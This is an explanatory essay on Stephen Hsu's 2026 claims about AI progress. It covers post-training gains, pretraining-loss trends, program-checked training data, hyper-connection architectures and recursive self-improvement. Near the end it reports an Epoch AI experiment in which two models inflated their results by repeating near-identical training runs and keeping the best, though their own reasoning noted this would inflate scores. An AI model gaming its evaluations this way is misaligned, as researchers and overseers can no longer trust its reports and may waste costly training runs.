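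There is little direct evidence on this. Hsu cited a talk by the AI researcher Noam Brown, who pointed out that existing tests do not measure what large teams of agents can do, because running such a team on a full set of problems takes too long. As far as Hsu knew, results kept improving with more agents and more time. That benefits anyone with a large budget, but it looks more like steady growth than a sudden change.

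Repeated attempts can also look like a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a checker recognises every correct solution. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% with a hundred independent attempts and nearly 100% with a thousand, without any cooperation between agents. A real phase transition would have to produce a higher success rate than this. Hsu presented the phase transition as a possibility and expected to know much more about it within a year.

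## Summer 2026: expert data, synthetic data and self-improving models

In a solo episode in summer 2026, Hsu credited most of the models' progress in science to post-training on expensive examples written by experts, though he was not certain. He thought pretraining had probably made the models only somewhat better. He said labs pay professors, postdocs and other scientists to solve problems and record their thinking as they work. Some of the material was synthetic, but he thought most of it still depended heavily on people.

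He called the method "brute force-ish", because engineers build a dataset for a particular skill and train the model on it. Ideally, models would get better by reasoning and checking things among themselves. But researchers at the labs had told him that they saw no slowdown, and he expected none for about another year. (His friends at Mechanize sell labs material for this kind of training.)

Public scores so far are consistent with the researchers' view. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 and two other models had scored higher. The best score therefore rose by more than 7 points in under eight months, after rising 8.6 points in the previous seven.

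### How much came from post-training?

OpenAI published figures in November 2026 that allow a partial test of Hsu's explanation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist gave the log-perplexity of its models before post-training. Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A Japanese summary of his reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

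| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. At Anthropic, scores rose from 130 to 140 across three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss. Hsu was therefore right to credit post-training with most of the progress in 2024 and 2025.

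His emphasis on expert-written examples is harder to confirm, because the figures separate pretraining from later training but do not divide later training into worked examples and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 largely with this kind of reinforcement learning, so a lab can get a strong reasoning model without paying experts to write out most of the steps.

Hsu's account also fits 2026 less well than the two years before it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 data points on pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss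 of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken nearly seven years. If the lower loss helped produce those results, pretraining has mattered more in 2026 than Hsu suggested. He did not have these figures when he recorded the episode.

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so the sudden change needs an explanation. OpenAI may have been catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in its March model, code-named Spud. If so, the rapid fall may not last.

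Part of it might also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the trend is an artefact, but the broader capability indexes show no matching break. To explain the mismatch, METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but so far this is only a hypothesis.

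None of this shows that the labs have found a large new supply of text, but they may not have needed one yet. According to Anthropic figures reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of Epoch AI's estimated stock. A lab that trains a smaller model for longer would use more, but a good deal of the stock would still be unused.

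### Training data that a program can check

Hsu thought the bottlenecks to better models were data and architecture, not writing code. He estimated that AI writes 90% or more of the code at the labs, and he had heard that the training loop for a huge model may be only a few hundred lines long.

Expert data is slow and expensive to produce, so Hsu imagined a language model working with a program that can guarantee its results. He mentioned Mathematica, which does symbolic mathematics, and Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check line by line.

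Suppose a lab asks a model to prove in Lean that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The model can show that this holds for n = 1, and then that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². If it writes 2n − 1 by mistake, the two sides don't match and Lean rejects the proof. The lab discards that attempt and trains the next model on one that passes.

Mathematica could do the same for integrals. If the model gives (x − 1)eˣ as the integral of xeˣ, the program differentiates the answer, gets xeˣ back and accepts it. Differentiating the wrong answer (x + 1)eˣ would give (x + 2)eˣ, so the program would reject it. Differentiation follows fixed rules, whereas integration often takes ingenuity, so checking the answer is easier than finding it. The lab can also differentiate millions of functions to get millions of integrals with known answers.

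Hsu spoke of training on program-checked answers as something for the future, but labs already used them to train reasoning models. The method is hard to extend to work that no program can check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant or that it was worth proving. A program could check the algebra in Hsu's physics paper, but it could not settle Oppenheim's objection that the condition tests for the wrong property. No program can check legal arguments or the choice of a research problem either, so labs still need expert judgement for these.

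Labs can also generate data without a checker. Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM* (2025) describes a system that selects good web documents on a subject, has open models write questions combining ideas from several documents, and generates an answer to each question. Models fine-tuned on this data improved predictably as the amount grew, but the gains were minor beyond 300 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model came close to its best performance with 1 trillion tokens, while a 3-billion-parameter model needed 4 trillion.

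The plateau comes early, at 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the amount of human text. But the experiments covered only fine-tuning, which starts from a model that has already learned from human text. This may be why the larger model needed less data, whereas under the Chinchilla rule for pretraining, larger models need more. None of the system's three steps checks the answers, so the plateau could be much higher or lower for proofs verified in Lean.

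Training each generation of models on the output of the last one also risks model collapse, a gradual loss of the variety in the original text. For example, suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text. If a very simple model that only reproduces word frequencies writes 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the word does not appear. A second model trained only on those 1,000 words would then never use it, and neither would any later model in the chain. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain a great many rare facts and phrases.

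Keeping the human text in every new training set largely avoids the problem, because each model can learn the rare word from the original. A checker removes false examples, but it cannot bring back a style of proof that the model has stopped producing. So even in mathematics, where checking is most reliable, a lab has reason to keep adding problems and proofs written by people.

### Hyper-connections

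Hsu thought people paid too little attention to architecture. He said the best possible design could easily be ten or a hundred times better than today's with the same compute budget. His example was manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which DeepSeek used in its V4 model. He chose DeepSeek because it publishes its methods, while the leading American labs keep theirs secret.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector:

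x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

Here x_l is the vector that enters layer l, and F is the calculation that the layer performs. Since x_l is also passed on as it is, later layers can use information from much earlier ones. Hsu described hyper-connections as side channels that let a layer leave information for another one several steps later, but ordinary transformers already have one such channel. Hyper-connections widen it into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. The formula, as *mHC-SSM* (2026) gives it with the layer's own weights left out here, is:

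x_(l+1) = H_res x_l + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x_l)

H_pre determines what the layer reads from the streams, H_post determines where it writes its result, and H_res mixes the streams before passing them on.

Hsu correctly explained that the original version, which he credited to ByteDance, made training unstable. This happens because changes to a signal compound as it passes through one H_res after another. Over 60 layers, a 10% increase per layer makes the signal about 300 times as large, while a 10% decrease per layer leaves less than 0.2% of it.

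However, Hsu described the remedy incorrectly. He said that DeepSeek made the squared entries in each row and column of the matrix add up to one. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the matrix must be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and the entries themselves add up to one in each row and column.

Hsu's condition allows signals to grow from layer to layer. With four streams, a matrix in which every entry is 1/2 meets the condition, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1, but it doubles four equal signals at every layer. After 60 layers they would be about 10^18 times as large. The doubly stochastic matrix with equal entries has 1/4 in every position and leaves four equal signals unchanged. No doubly stochastic matrix can increase the overall size of a signal, and the product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds for any number of layers.

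Hsu may have been thinking of orthogonal matrices. The squared entries in each row and each column of these matrices do add up to one, but the rows must also be at right angles to each other, and so must the columns. A later variant, *oHC* (2026), uses orthogonal matrices.

DeepSeek imposes its condition by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn. Twenty rounds come close to the condition but don't meet it exactly. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) meets it exactly by building the matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only change the order of the streams. In Yang and Gao's experiments, this version performed at least as well as DeepSeek's and trained faster. The improvement from such a small change supports Hsu's view that the designs are not yet optimal, but it is little evidence about whether a hundredfold gain is possible.

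Past progress suggests that such a gain would be hard to reach. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public model designs and datasets representing the years 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better architecture and training methods had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. On this evidence, data was the more important of Hsu's two bottlenecks, although the study covered pretraining text, not the expert examples he had in mind.

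The result might be different for large models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per run, about a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Anthropic gave as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models, so they could have missed much of the benefit of a new architecture at full size.

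### Could a model improve its own design?

Hsu thought AI models might soon do the kind of work DeepSeek's researchers had done. A model would study its own architecture and propose a change. It would train a small model, of perhaps 8 billion parameters, to test whether the change improved performance with the same amount of data. If so, it would use the change in its successor, which ought to be better at finding the next improvement. This is recursive self-improvement, and Hsu said a faster rise in benchmark scores might be a sign that it had begun.

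Hsu followed the models' progress in mathematics and physics partly because he considered research on neural networks very similar work. He thought DeepSeek had combined ideas already in the literature and had not needed a leap like special relativity. In summer 2026 he did not think the models were quite good enough, but he said there could be "really significant" self-improvement within a year or two.

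He argued that AI would help because the possible combinations of known ideas exceed what the labs can test. His example of 10 options of one kind, 20 of another and 30 of a third gives only 6,000 combinations, which is too few to make the point. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^21 operations, so testing them all would take about 4.6 × 10^25, less than half of one run of 10^26 operations. The real number of combinations is much larger, and a model that could pick out the promising ones would save a great deal of compute. But a small test may reject a change that would have worked well in a large model, which is the problem Davidson describes.

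*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment close to the first half of Hsu's loop, though on post-training methods instead of architecture. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method. It compared their results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for slower training. Fable 5 did not improve performance.

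Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best ones, although they wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. If scores vary randomly by about one point between identical runs, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even with no real improvement. This is a serious problem for Hsu's loop, in which the model decides whether its own idea has worked. A lab that trained a successor because of such a result could waste a very expensive run.

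Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better but still could not fully match it. Owen and Bye concluded that having an idea and carrying it out were both bottlenecks. They also said that progress had been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI can speed up research well before it can do a whole project alone, and the evidence for the speedup is stronger. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The public version of METR's report leaves out much of the evidence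 for that view.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimated what such a doubling would require. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if AI does not speed up the growth in computing power, methods have to improve two or three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra thought the required speedup might now be about ten times, because the easier discoveries are made first. By these estimates, the partly automated version of Hsu's loop may already have begun, earlier than he expected.

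The blogger nostalgebraist has suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the recent acceleration could instead be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning that reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If so, post-training made Anthropic's models better, as Hsu believed, but the models did little to improve themselves. A second acceleration at either company would be harder to explain this way.
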